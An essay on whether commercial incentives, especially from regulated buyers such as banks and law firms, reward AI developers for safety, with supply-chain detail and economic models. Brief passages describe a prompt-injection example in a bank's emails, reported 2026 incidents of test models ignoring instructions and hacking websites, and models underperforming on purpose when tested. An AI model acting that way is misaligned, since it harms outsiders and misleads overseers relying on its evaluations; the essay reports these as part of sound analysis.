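# Commercial Incentives for AI Developers to Be Seen as Safe: Perceived Risk and Sales to Banks, Law Firms and Other Regulated Buyers

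## How AI reaches banks and law firms, and what "safe" means to each party

The commercial incentive for AI safety is the money an AI company can earn by making its products safe, or lose by letting them be dangerous. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general AI models, which can read, write, program and answer questions, and sell access to them. Much of that access goes to other businesses, some of which, such as banks, law firms and hospitals, answer to a regulator for what their suppliers' products do. Many people argue that these customers will avoid a supplier that looks dangerous, so developers have a financial reason to build safe systems whether or not a law requires it. The strength of this argument depends on who buys from whom and what each party means by "safe".

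### One sale, from the developer to the law firm

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, is a useful example because it publishes the names of its suppliers. When a lawyer uploads a contract and asks Harvey's software to find the unusual clauses, Harvey passes the text to a large model trained by another company. In May 2025 Harvey was adding two such models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025) explained that it would reach them through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex, cloud services that rent out access to AI models. A lawyer's question can therefore go from the law firm to Harvey and then to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, even though Anthropic may have no contract with the law firm. Harvey and the law firm are both deployers, meaning organisations that use or resell a developer's model in their own work or products.

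The route from AI developer to buyer sometimes changes. Harvey (2025) at one point listed Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as its AI subprocessors, meaning companies that handle customers' data on its behalf. Its later *Subprocessor List* includes Anthropic itself, although customers who have chosen to keep their processing outside the United States may still get Anthropic's model, Claude, through Amazon or Google.

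Large banks often buy AI through fewer intermediaries. In Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new partnership to supply JPMorgan Chase. The bank also takes part in an Anthropic programme that gives early access to cybersecurity models. The IARDC, the body that disciplines lawyers in Illinois, explains to its members the trade-off in buying straight from the developer. One company then controls both the model and the computers it runs on, so the user has no direct control over how that company stores the data, but also isn't directly responsible for keeping the system secure.

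Anthropic made 47% of its sales through cloud companies in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on the prospectus. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them. Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service for these sales, and the cloud company bills the customer. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell AI that competes with it.

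A buyer can say no at several points along this route. A cloud company can leave a model out of its catalogue. Harvey's engineers evaluated Claude and Gemini before adding them and could have turned them down. A law firm can decline to buy Harvey's product or object later. Harvey lets customers sign up for notice of new subprocessors and gives an address for their concerns, though being able to raise concerns is much weaker than having a veto. A customer who pays by use can also use less. Reuters reported that many of Anthropic's biggest customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop.

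Leaving is easier for a buyer that already has a second supplier. The research company Evident found that OpenAI's technology was behind a third of AI uses at the world's 50 largest banks, down from half the year before. In *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*, Evident's co-founder told Computer Weekly that many leading banks favour "model agnosticism", meaning they avoid tying their systems to one developer. Harvey gives a similar reason for using several developers' models in *Why Harvey is multi-model by design*, republished by the Legal Support Network.

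So the threat to walk away is real, but often an intermediary is the one able to make it. A law firm that trusts Harvey may never form an opinion of Anthropic, and the IARDC warns that lawyers often use a model only through a product sold under another company's brand. Its example is a PDF program whose summarise button most likely sends the document's text to an outside developer's model.

### What makes a buyer "regulated"

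A regulated buyer remains responsible for work it outsources. If a bank hires a company to screen loan applications and the company's software rejects people unlawfully, the supervisor holds the bank responsible. If a lawyer cites a court decision that a chatbot invented, the judge holds the lawyer responsible. The supplier may owe the buyer compensation under their contract, but that doesn't reduce the buyer's duty. The same applies to the direct purchases the IARDC discusses, where a user who has no part in running the system's security is still responsible for having chosen the system.

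A shop that uses AI to write product descriptions can decide for itself how much risk to take, but a bank must be able to justify its choice to supervisors who can punish it. Their rules also cover how the bank checks its suppliers. The commercial argument for safety therefore relies heavily on regulated buyers, which have more to lose from a bad supplier than most customers do and employ staff to look for reasons to reject one.

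### Safe for whom

People use the word "safe" for at least five properties of an AI system. One is reliability, which matters most in ordinary office work. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes Kate Jensen, the head of Anthropic's business in the Americas, as saying that customers want to know, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Another is data protection, which law firms ask about next. Harvey states in its *Privacy Center* that its contracts forbid its AI suppliers to train their models on customers' material. A third is control of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and other software with limited human direction. This has become pressing as companies adopt agents and worry that they will do more than their owners allowed.

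Resistance to misuse means the model refuses to help people who want to do damage. Kahn writes that Anthropic's methods include removing certain information, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from the training data and running additional AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's replies. Avoidance of catastrophe concerns the most severe feared harms. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from systems that people misuse or that act with a high degree of autonomy, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

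The commercial importance of each safety property depends on whether its failure would harm the buyer or its clients, or people who had no part in the sale.

| Meaning of "safe" | Harm to the buyer if it fails | Harm to outsiders if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers | A brief cites a case that does not exist | Usually small: a reader relies on something wrong that the buyer published |
| Protection of data | A client's files leak | The files also name people who were never clients |
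| Control of agents | An agent makes a payment that nobody approved | An agent breaks into another company's website |
| Resistance to misuse | Someone tricks the bank's chatbot into revealing secrets | A stranger uses the model to attack a hospital |
| Avoidance of catastrophe | The buyer suffers along with everyone else | Nearly all of the damage |

Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors.

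A sale can go through without the concerns in the right-hand column coming up. When Harvey added Claude and Gemini, it said they improved its results in certain contexts, and it made a promise about customers' data. Both matter to a law firm, but neither depends on whether a stranger could use Gemini to plan a cyberattack. A firm could be entirely satisfied with Harvey's explanation and sign without asking about that.

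The two columns do affect each other, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* recounts incidents in 2026 in which AI models under test ignored instructions, hacked companies and broke into government websites. The victims were outsiders, but a bank about to give an agent access to its payment system could reasonably take those break-ins as a warning about what the agent might do there, and hold back. A danger has this effect only when it resembles the buyer's own use of the product. A model's ability to help design a biological weapon is little evidence of how well it will summarise loan files.

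### Why a buyer might not pay for safety

Two ideas from economics explain most of the difficulty, and it is easy to run them together.

An externality is a harm that a transaction causes to people outside it and that neither buyer nor seller has a financial reason to avoid. Factory smoke is the usual example, because it harms neighbours who have no part in the sales between the factory and its customers. Misuse of AI can work the same way. If someone attacks a hospital with the same model a bank has bought, the patients had no say in the deal between the bank and the developer. Even a bank that fears such attacks on itself gains little by refusing to buy, because the attacker can still get the model from the developer. The bank would give up a useful tool and remain just as exposed.

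AI developers know more about the quality of their models than buyers can find out, a problem called information asymmetry. A developer can test a model at length and has access to its inner workings. The buyer sees sample answers, the results of any tests on its own documents, and the system card, in which the developer reports its tests of the model's abilities, limits and risks. Ordinary reliability is the easiest thing for a buyer to judge, since a law firm can feed in old contracts and check the results. It is harder to judge the risk of a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand uses, or of anything that happens inside a supplier's supplier. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the automation company Avantra, thinks it reasonable to ask AI companies about their weak points but would not act on their replies alone. He told ITPro, in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO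 prospectus about vendor dependency*, that he would rely on several suppliers and his own monitoring rather than on questionnaires.

Outside testing or honest disclosure should help when the problem is information asymmetry, because the buyer would pay for a safer product if it could recognise one. (Kahn notes that independent public benchmarks supported the view that Claude was more secure.) Testing and disclosure may not solve an externality, because the buyer may know exactly how dangerous a model is to others and still have no reason to pay more for a safer one.

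### How danger becomes a cost to the developer

Risk can cost a developer money through lost sales, legal liability and government restriction. Developers lose sales mostly over harm to the buyer, for the reasons above. Legal liability can in principle also cover harm to outsiders, who may sue. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for that year, to settle a claim by authors, and Kahn writes that a defeat in court might have bankrupted it. The case shows how much a lawsuit can cost an AI company, but it concerned pirated books in Anthropic's possession rather than a model misbehaving.

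A government can restrict an AI model because of a danger that no customer cares about, and the restriction can then make customers care by interrupting their work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models. Karstens told ITPro that the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. He said that companies that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. Banks' risk departments do take this kind of interruption into account.

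How much this pressure affects a developer depends on how much of its income comes from businesses. Consumers brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months ahead of the company's forecast, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Anthropic has depended on businesses for longer, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts their share of its revenue at roughly 80%. Google can fall back on advertising, whereas "substantially all" of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI tools, according to the prospectus passage cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

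Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Two customers, whom the prospectus does not name, each accounted for 12% of its 2025 revenue. This concentration eased somewhat from January to September 2026, when no customer exceeded 10% and the five largest together made up about a quarter, according to ITPro. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. The research firm Sacra calculates that they supplied 74% of revenue, with some 40 million smaller customers supplying the rest.

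These totals cover all business customers and do not separate banks, hospitals and law firms from the rest. Anysphere, one of the heavy users of Claude that Kahn describes, makes the programming tool Cursor, which relies on Claude, and a software company of that sort has no professional regulator. The figures establish that large customers could hurt Anthropic by leaving, but it is unclear whether the customers that could hurt it most also have the strictest duties.

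People who agree on all of this still disagree about how much the market rewards safety. Some think customers already reward it, because banks will choose and keep paying for a model that follows instructions and protects confidential information. Others think the market pays too little for safety, because buyers can't check much of what developers tell them and have no financial stake in harm to outsiders. Still others think most purchases depend on capability and price, whatever buyers say about danger.

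## The case that customers reward safe AI

The best-known proponents of this view are the founders of Anthropic, who have a large financial stake in it. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder who was then the company's policy chief, described it as a bet in an interview with Perrigo for *Inside Anthropic*: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money." Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Kahn that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and what large companies want to buy. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president, made the argument from the customer's side at Stanford's business school, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Her examples were hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and harmful answers, both failures that a customer would notice. She said that no business wants more of either from Claude, and that businesses are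 rightly averse to risk, so "It's actually really good for business to be safe."

### From training to sales

Most chatbots learn from people who rate their answers. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that this makes them hard to explain, because the only reason anyone can give for an answer is that thousands of raters liked that sort of answer. Anthropic's alternative, constitutional AI, trains the model to follow a written set of principles, which he said made it easier to control.

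Suppose a bank uses an AI model to read customers' emails and draft replies, and one email contains a line telling the model to attach somebody else's bank statement. This trick is known as prompt injection. The bank needs a model that follows the bank's instructions and ignores the planted one. The same ability helps when a stranger tries to talk the model into explaining how to make a pathogen, because in both cases the model has to keep following its rules while someone tries to make it break them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gave a similar summary of Dario Amodei's position, that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster.

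If that is right, the bank pays for the steadier model, and other developers see the sale and have to make their own models as steady. Dario Amodei calls this hoped-for result a "race to the top". He also thinks that selling to businesses gives a developer better motives than selling to the public. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to depend on advertising, which rewards products that are hard to stop using.

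Amodei's favourite example of rivals catching up is the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other developers published similar policies within months, he said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but it isn't clear whether customers influenced them. The companies could equally have been thinking of legislators or their own staff. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's article that the profit motive could easily override voluntary commitments of this kind.

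Some safety research also has no buyer for a long time. Anthropic began working early on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this work had no commercial value for about four years, and that the company funded it anyway because it considered the knowledge a public good. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it counts against the theory that customers pay for safety. Safety and commercial value overlap most in making models obey instructions, and less in research that might matter most if a future model tried to hide what it was doing.

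### The evidence, and who supplies it

The most specific testimony comes from Nick Johnston, who said that finance and health care customers steered Salesforce towards Claude on security grounds. His own team manages the deal he was describing, and Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic. Perrigo's TIME article disclosed that investment and the fact that Salesforce's chief executive owns the magazine. Johnston was reporting other people's opinions, and Kahn neither names a bank or hospital nor says how many of them asked.

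Still, the account is some evidence for the theory. A partner who only wanted to flatter Anthropic could have praised Claude's programming, the more obvious choice. Johnston instead singled out security and tied it to the two industries where the theory predicts it should matter.

Sales figures suggest that Anthropic leads the business market, but they don't show why customers chose it. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had about a third of the market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. Figures that the two developers gave their own investors show a smaller lead, with Anthropic making $3.1 billion from selling other companies direct access to its models and OpenAI making $2.9 billion. Kahn thinks Claude won most of its business customers by being better at work such as coding.

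Anthropic acts as if safety helps it sell. In an information sheet for corporate customers, it introduces itself as "Your partner in safer, more responsible AI". It would probably lead with something else if it thought customers didn't care about safety, though the sheet isn't evidence that they paid more because of it. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic's safety positioning with assuring corporate buyers that Claude is less risky than its competitors, but suggests that Dario Amodei's constant talk of danger may be part of AI's trust problem.

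### A safeguard that customers helped to redesign

A dispute in 2026 is better evidence of what regulated buyers want, because they had to respond to an actual safety measure. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep business customers' exchanges with its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. Many regulated buyers were used to zero data retention, under which the developer checks each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic said it made the change because skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks one exchange at a time will miss the pattern.

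According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI continues to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

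Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that companies in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about where sensitive material could go. They didn't mind having suspicious activity reviewed, but they objected to Anthropic's staff doing it, since the logs might contain privileged legal documents or drug safety reports that only certain people may read.

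Anthropic spent months on a new design with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, set out what such a bank would need, covering who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated software can access, and when a human may look.

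Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced the resulting system in September, and the rollout began in late November. Customers keep the 30 days of logs in their own cloud storage, under their own keys. Anthropic's software scans the logs for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen login details. If it finds something, the customer gets the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversation that triggered it.

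This gives considerable support to the commercial case. Some of the world's most heavily supervised companies put months of work into the design of a safety system, and the result still stores the logs and looks for attackers. The companies also agreed to handle the alerts themselves, which takes staff. They had their own reason to do so, because a thief who uses a bank's login to attack someone else also has access to the bank's account.

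But the episode began with customers resisting a measure meant mainly to protect other people, while a competitor offered them a way around it. In September Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on two Fable models until the new system was ready, so it went without those customers' logs, which it had said it needed to catch the most sophisticated misuse. The final design also relies on the customer to act on a warning, which may not work well if a senior employee is misusing the model. Buyers rewarded the version of the safeguard that protected their own secrets, and the protection of outsiders survived because Anthropic insisted on it.

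### Reputation as an asset

A law firm can't inspect a developer's training process, and it would struggle to prove in court that the developer had cut corners. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, explains why a seller might keep its promises anyway. In their model, a seller promises high quality and buyers can't judge it until they have used the product. The seller could deliver something cheaper to make and keep the difference, but only once, because buyers would find out, tell one another and never come back.

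The threat of losing customers deters cheating only if the seller profits from keeping them. If the price barely covers the cost of a good product, cheating pays, so buyers who want honest quality have to pay more than it costs to make. That extra profit attracts competitors. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers compete for it by spending on things that become worthless if the seller loses its reputation, such as advertising and a well-known brand. This spending uses up the extra profit and reassures customers, who can see how much the seller would lose by cheating.

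In an invented example, banks and other cautious buyers might pay an AI developer $200 million a year more, after costs, than they would pay a developer they trusted less. The developer discounts future income by 10% a year because money that arrives later is worth less than money today. If the extra payments continued forever, they would be worth $200 million divided by 0.10, or $2 billion, today.

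Now the developer considers skipping a safety test to release a model sooner. If nobody finds out, it keeps the $2 billion. If the story comes out, it loses all of it. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is 0.2 × $2 billion = $400 million, so skipping the test pays only if it saves more than $400 million. In general, skipping pays when

saving > chance of discovery × yearly premium ÷ discount rate.

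The result depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

| Chance that the skipped test comes to light | Skipping pays if it saves more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million |
| 5% | $100 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 90% | $1.8 billion |

In Klein and Leffler's original model, the chance of discovery is effectively 100%, because every buyer learns the truth by using the product. That is roughly true of ordinary reliability, which buyers can check for themselves. But if a developer skipped testing whether its AI model would help someone build a weapon, a law firm could use the model every day for years without finding out. Discovery would have to come from a leak, an outside tester or a disaster.

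Perhaps only half of the customers would care enough to leave, which would lower the threshold at 20% from $400 million to $200 million. For a danger that falls entirely on outsiders, the share who would leave could be much lower than half. The premium may also not last. Kahn describes an industry where performance rankings can shift overnight. If a better rival had a 30% chance each year of wiping out the premium anyway, the $2 billion would shrink to about $350 million, and skipping the test would be profitable once it saved $70 million. A developer that expects to lose its lead soon has much less reason to protect its reputation.

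Skipping a test mostly saves time, which can also be worth a lot of money. Anthropic had Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the AI boom. Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Dario Amodei has agreed that the commercial consequences were real. A saving of that size would exceed every threshold in the table. The thresholds rise in proportion to the premium, so a developer earning $2 billion a year from its reputation would have ten times as much to protect. But Anthropic had no such income in 2022, so the reputation model can't explain why it waited.

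Its own principles are a likelier explanation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. So Anthropic's good behaviour is weak evidence of what customers could get from a developer that cared only about profit. Dario Amodei doesn't claim that the market already makes developers behave well. He compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off, and said he wanted to change the industry so that the dilemma went away. By his account, the race to the top is partly something he hopes to bring about.

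Daniela Amodei made a related admission at Stanford, saying that safety and sales were completely aligned "until pretty recently" but now pull against each other over time. When Anthropic held back its Mythos class of models for fear of cyberattacks, she said, customers supported cyber defence but still wanted the model, and telling them to wait was uncomfortable. Some of the customers whose trust is supposed to reward caution were therefore asking for less caution.

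A developer can also damage its reputation by refusing to allow dangerous uses of its models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic plainly believes that looking risky reduces sales, but in this case it looked risky to some buyers because it had limited how its product could be used.

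### The argument without a sales pitch

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who don't sell AI models, reach a partly similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They expect it to spread even more slowly in fields where a mistake can kill someone or ruin a company. A hospital and its regulator will want evidence before software is used in diagnosis, and suppliers that fail in such fields suffer commercially.

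In this version of the argument, restraint comes from the organisations that use the product, so it works even if developers aren't virtuous and don't care about their reputations. It fits the summer of 2026 quite well, when regulated companies held off from using Anthropic's best models until they could do so within their own rules. It also depends less on how well a model resists misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse belong elsewhere. Phishing, for example, is better fought in email systems and browsers than in the model that might write the email. If they are right, it matters less that a bank has little reason to pay a developer to stop strangers from misusing a model, but if not, their argument covers only dangers that reach the public through a careful organisation's use of AI.

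Proponents support the argument with the history of self-driving cars, where careful companies have outlasted careless ones. Their example of a careless company is Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. Instead of staying put, the car drove about 20 feet to the kerb with the victim pinned beneath it. According to *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, and California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

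Waymo, its main competitor, is still operating. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* counts two deaths and one serious injury in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, none of which were the Waymo's fault. One crash involved a person driving through the city at about 98 miles an hour.

The comparison is encouraging in one respect, since Cruise faced heavy penalties even though the person it injured was a passer-by. But a robotaxi accident happens on a public street, the car can be traced to its owner, and investigators can ask for the recordings. When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, it may never become clear which model helped. Customers also don't appear to have caused Cruise's demise, as the documented penalties came from a settlement, a regulator and its parent company. Waymo's good safety record has helped it less than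 its owners might have hoped. According to Noema, the industry's biggest problem in winning people over is that strong safety data hasn't made the public trust the cars more.

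## The case that the market pays too little for safety

Critics of the commercial argument don't usually deny that customers care about safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from a result that most economists of product safety accept. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers can find out too, an unsafe product sells for less or doesn't sell at all. It also damages the company's reputation and may bring lawsuits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think AI fits this description worse than most products do, because buyers know too little, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and competition pushes each developer to hurry.

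Researchers who make this case reason as if developers cared only about profit, although they find that implausible. Employees who don't want to hurt anyone will nearly always push a company towards more care, so a developer that cares only about profit is close to the worst case. It is also the right case for testing the commercial argument for safety, which should hold even for a developer with no scruples.

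### What buyers can't find out

Askell and colleagues think buyers of advanced AI are in much the same position as airline passengers, who can't inspect the software that flies the plane. Even experts struggle to explain why a neural network, the kind of system behind modern AI models, gave a particular answer. Buyers who can't judge how risky each model is can't offer less money for the riskier one.

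In a hypothetical market, half the AI models are sound and worth $100,000 a year to a law firm, and the other half have hidden defects and are worth $20,000. A firm that can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $60,000. If a sound model costs $70,000 to supply, its developer loses money on every sale and either leaves the market or stops spending what it takes to make the model sound. Only defective models remain, and the price drops to $20,000. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

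Since business buyers can check everyday quality for themselves, the lemons problem applies mostly to rare failures. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but Askell and colleagues point out that this leaves everyone exposed to those accidents in the meantime, and waiting does not protect anyone from an irreversible disaster.

Developers may not know how safe their models are either. Askell and colleagues warn that an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety without meaning to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some models have performed below their ability when tested. A bank could therefore receive an honest test report that was wrong. Developers also withhold much of what they know,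 including details of their training data and safety problems that arose during development. They have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting a model from attackers.

### Harm that never reaches the buyer

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues use the case to show that a defective product can injure people who never bought it, such as pedestrians and other drivers. But car buyers want working brakes for their own safety, so pedestrians get a good deal of protection without paying for it.

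Other products give outsiders less of this free protection. Courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial, and if the software is biased, it harms the accused rather than the authority that bought it. With facial recognition, the buyer may be the one who causes the harm, since a government that wants to track its critics has no use for a safeguard that would prevent it. Askell and colleagues note that Microsoft recognized that the technology could be used to violate people's privacy or suppress political speech, and asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards.

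The size of a disaster matters too, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion. Its expected loss is therefore only $10 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger. Insurance could narrow the gap, though Askell and colleagues observe that a large enough harm would exceed an insurer's funds as well.

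Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If AI-generated text slowly makes people trust online sources less, each person loses too little to make a legal claim worthwhile. If the damage takes ten years to appear, the managers who caused it may have left. Harm is hard to trace because developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility for what a model does, and because outsiders can't see how the developer managed the risk. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, where the price of the tool doesn't reflect the harm to victims. In the reputation model, the chance of discovery is close to zero when nobody can trace the harm.

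Harm from an AI model is easier to trace to the developer when it passes through a regulated buyer. A customer who loses money to a bank's faulty AI agent knows which bank it was, and the bank knows which developer supplied the model. That chain doesn't exist when a criminal uses the same model directly.

Buyers also impose an externality on one another. Bengio and colleagues describe how a small number of models now support products in finance, health care and education, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. A bank that picks the most popular model may be choosing sensibly for itself while slightly raising the risk that several banks fail on the same day.

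### The race between developers

Competition can further weaken the reward for safety. Suppose two developers are finishing similar models, and each can either test its model thoroughly or rush it out. The profits below are invented.

| | The other developer tests | The other developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| This developer rushes | $14 billion | $5 billion |

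Each developer earns more by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and earn $5 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They compare it with a price war, which also leaves the companies worse off but benefits their customers. A race to cut safety work can leave the public worse off as well.

Customers can change these payoffs by leaving a developer that rushes. In this example, testing becomes the better choice in every case once rushing costs more than $4 billion in lost sales. Suppose customers would withdraw $5 billion in sales if they found out that a developer had rushed. If they always find out, that is enough. If they find out only one time in five, the expected loss is $1 billion and rushing is still the better choice. They would have to find out more than four times in five to make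 testing the better choice in every case, so poor information makes the race worse.

Drug companies also gain from being first to market, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers have together made unsafe products expensive enough to keep standards at an acceptable level. Customers are only part of that explanation, since a drug company also can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

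The argument depends on how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues admit that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. Anthropic's history offers some support for the view that being first matters less, since it gave up a head start in 2022 and still appears to have become the leader in the business market. Business customers can switch when a better model arrives, so a delay of a few months may do little lasting damage, though the developer loses sales in the meantime.

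More recent theory also suggests that a race isn't inevitable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government help. In its model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate while two companies choose how fast to advance. The leader goes beyond what is known to be safe by an amount it chooses, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Each company has a reason to respect the pause because breaking it could start a race in which neither pauses. The arrangement is easier to sustain if the companies also count some of the losses to society.

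Companies can slow down together only if each knows what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. It also divides the incentive to race into three parts: wanting profits sooner, ignoring harm to others and competing for first place. If that is correct, a developer with no competitors would still go too fast, because the first two would remain.

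### One developer and two travel agencies

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, sets the race aside and studies an ordinary sale. One developer supplies a model to several companies that compete with one another. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The parties act in four stages:

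1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. The developer bargains with each agency separately over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and this determines their prices.

Everyone looks ahead, so the developer chooses its spending in stage 1 knowing how the later stages will go. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

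c = a + b/n^β.

Here c is the unit cost, including the cost of accidents, and a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model. The number n is the amount of safety training data behind the agency's chatbot. It combines the agency's own data with the developer's, which counts for less because it matches the agency's work less closely. The number b is the extra cost per unit when n is 1, the starting level, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents.

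With the invented values a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and β = 0.5, the unit cost is 0.30 + 0.20/2 = 0.40 at n = 4, 0.30 + 0.20/4 = 0.35 at n = 16, and 0.30 + 0.20/8 = 0.325 at n = 64. Each fourfold increase in data saves half as much as the one before.

The fourth stage shows what an agency gains from the lower cost. Suppose there are two agencies and the market size is 1. Their services are partly interchangeable, with a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Leave out the developer's fee. If an agency sells q and its competitor sells r, the agency's price is 1 − q − 0.5r, and its profit is q × (1 − q − 0.5r − c). When both agencies choose their best quantities, an agency with unit cost c whose competitor has unit cost d sells

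q = (1.5 − 2c + 0.5d) / 3.75,

and its profit is q².

| Unit costs | Profit of the first agency | Profit of the second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.40 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 |
| First 0.35, second 0.40 | 0.0711 | 0.0544 |
| Both 0.35 | 0.0676 | 0.0676 |

If only one agency cuts its cost, it gains 0.0135. Part of that gain comes from customers it takes from the other agency, which loses 0.0032, so the two together gain only 0.0104 (figures are rounded).

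If the extra safety training costs 0.012, the first agency will buy it because it gains 0.0135. The second agency will then buy it too, because doing so raises its profit before the training cost from 0.0544 to 0.0676, which is also a gain of more than 0.012. Both agencies end up with 0.0676 − 0.012 = 0.0556, less than the 0.0576 they started with. This is why Tsoy finds that competing buyers generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

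Spending that leaves the agencies worse off can still be worthwhile overall. In the example, competition passes some of the saving on to travellers by lowering the price from 0.64 to 0.61. Travellers gain 0.015 in total, while the two agencies together lose 0.004. Tsoy shows that buyers can overspend even counting their customers' gains, but only if there are enough competitors or their products are similar enough. With a substitutability of 0.5, that would take at least eight agencies.

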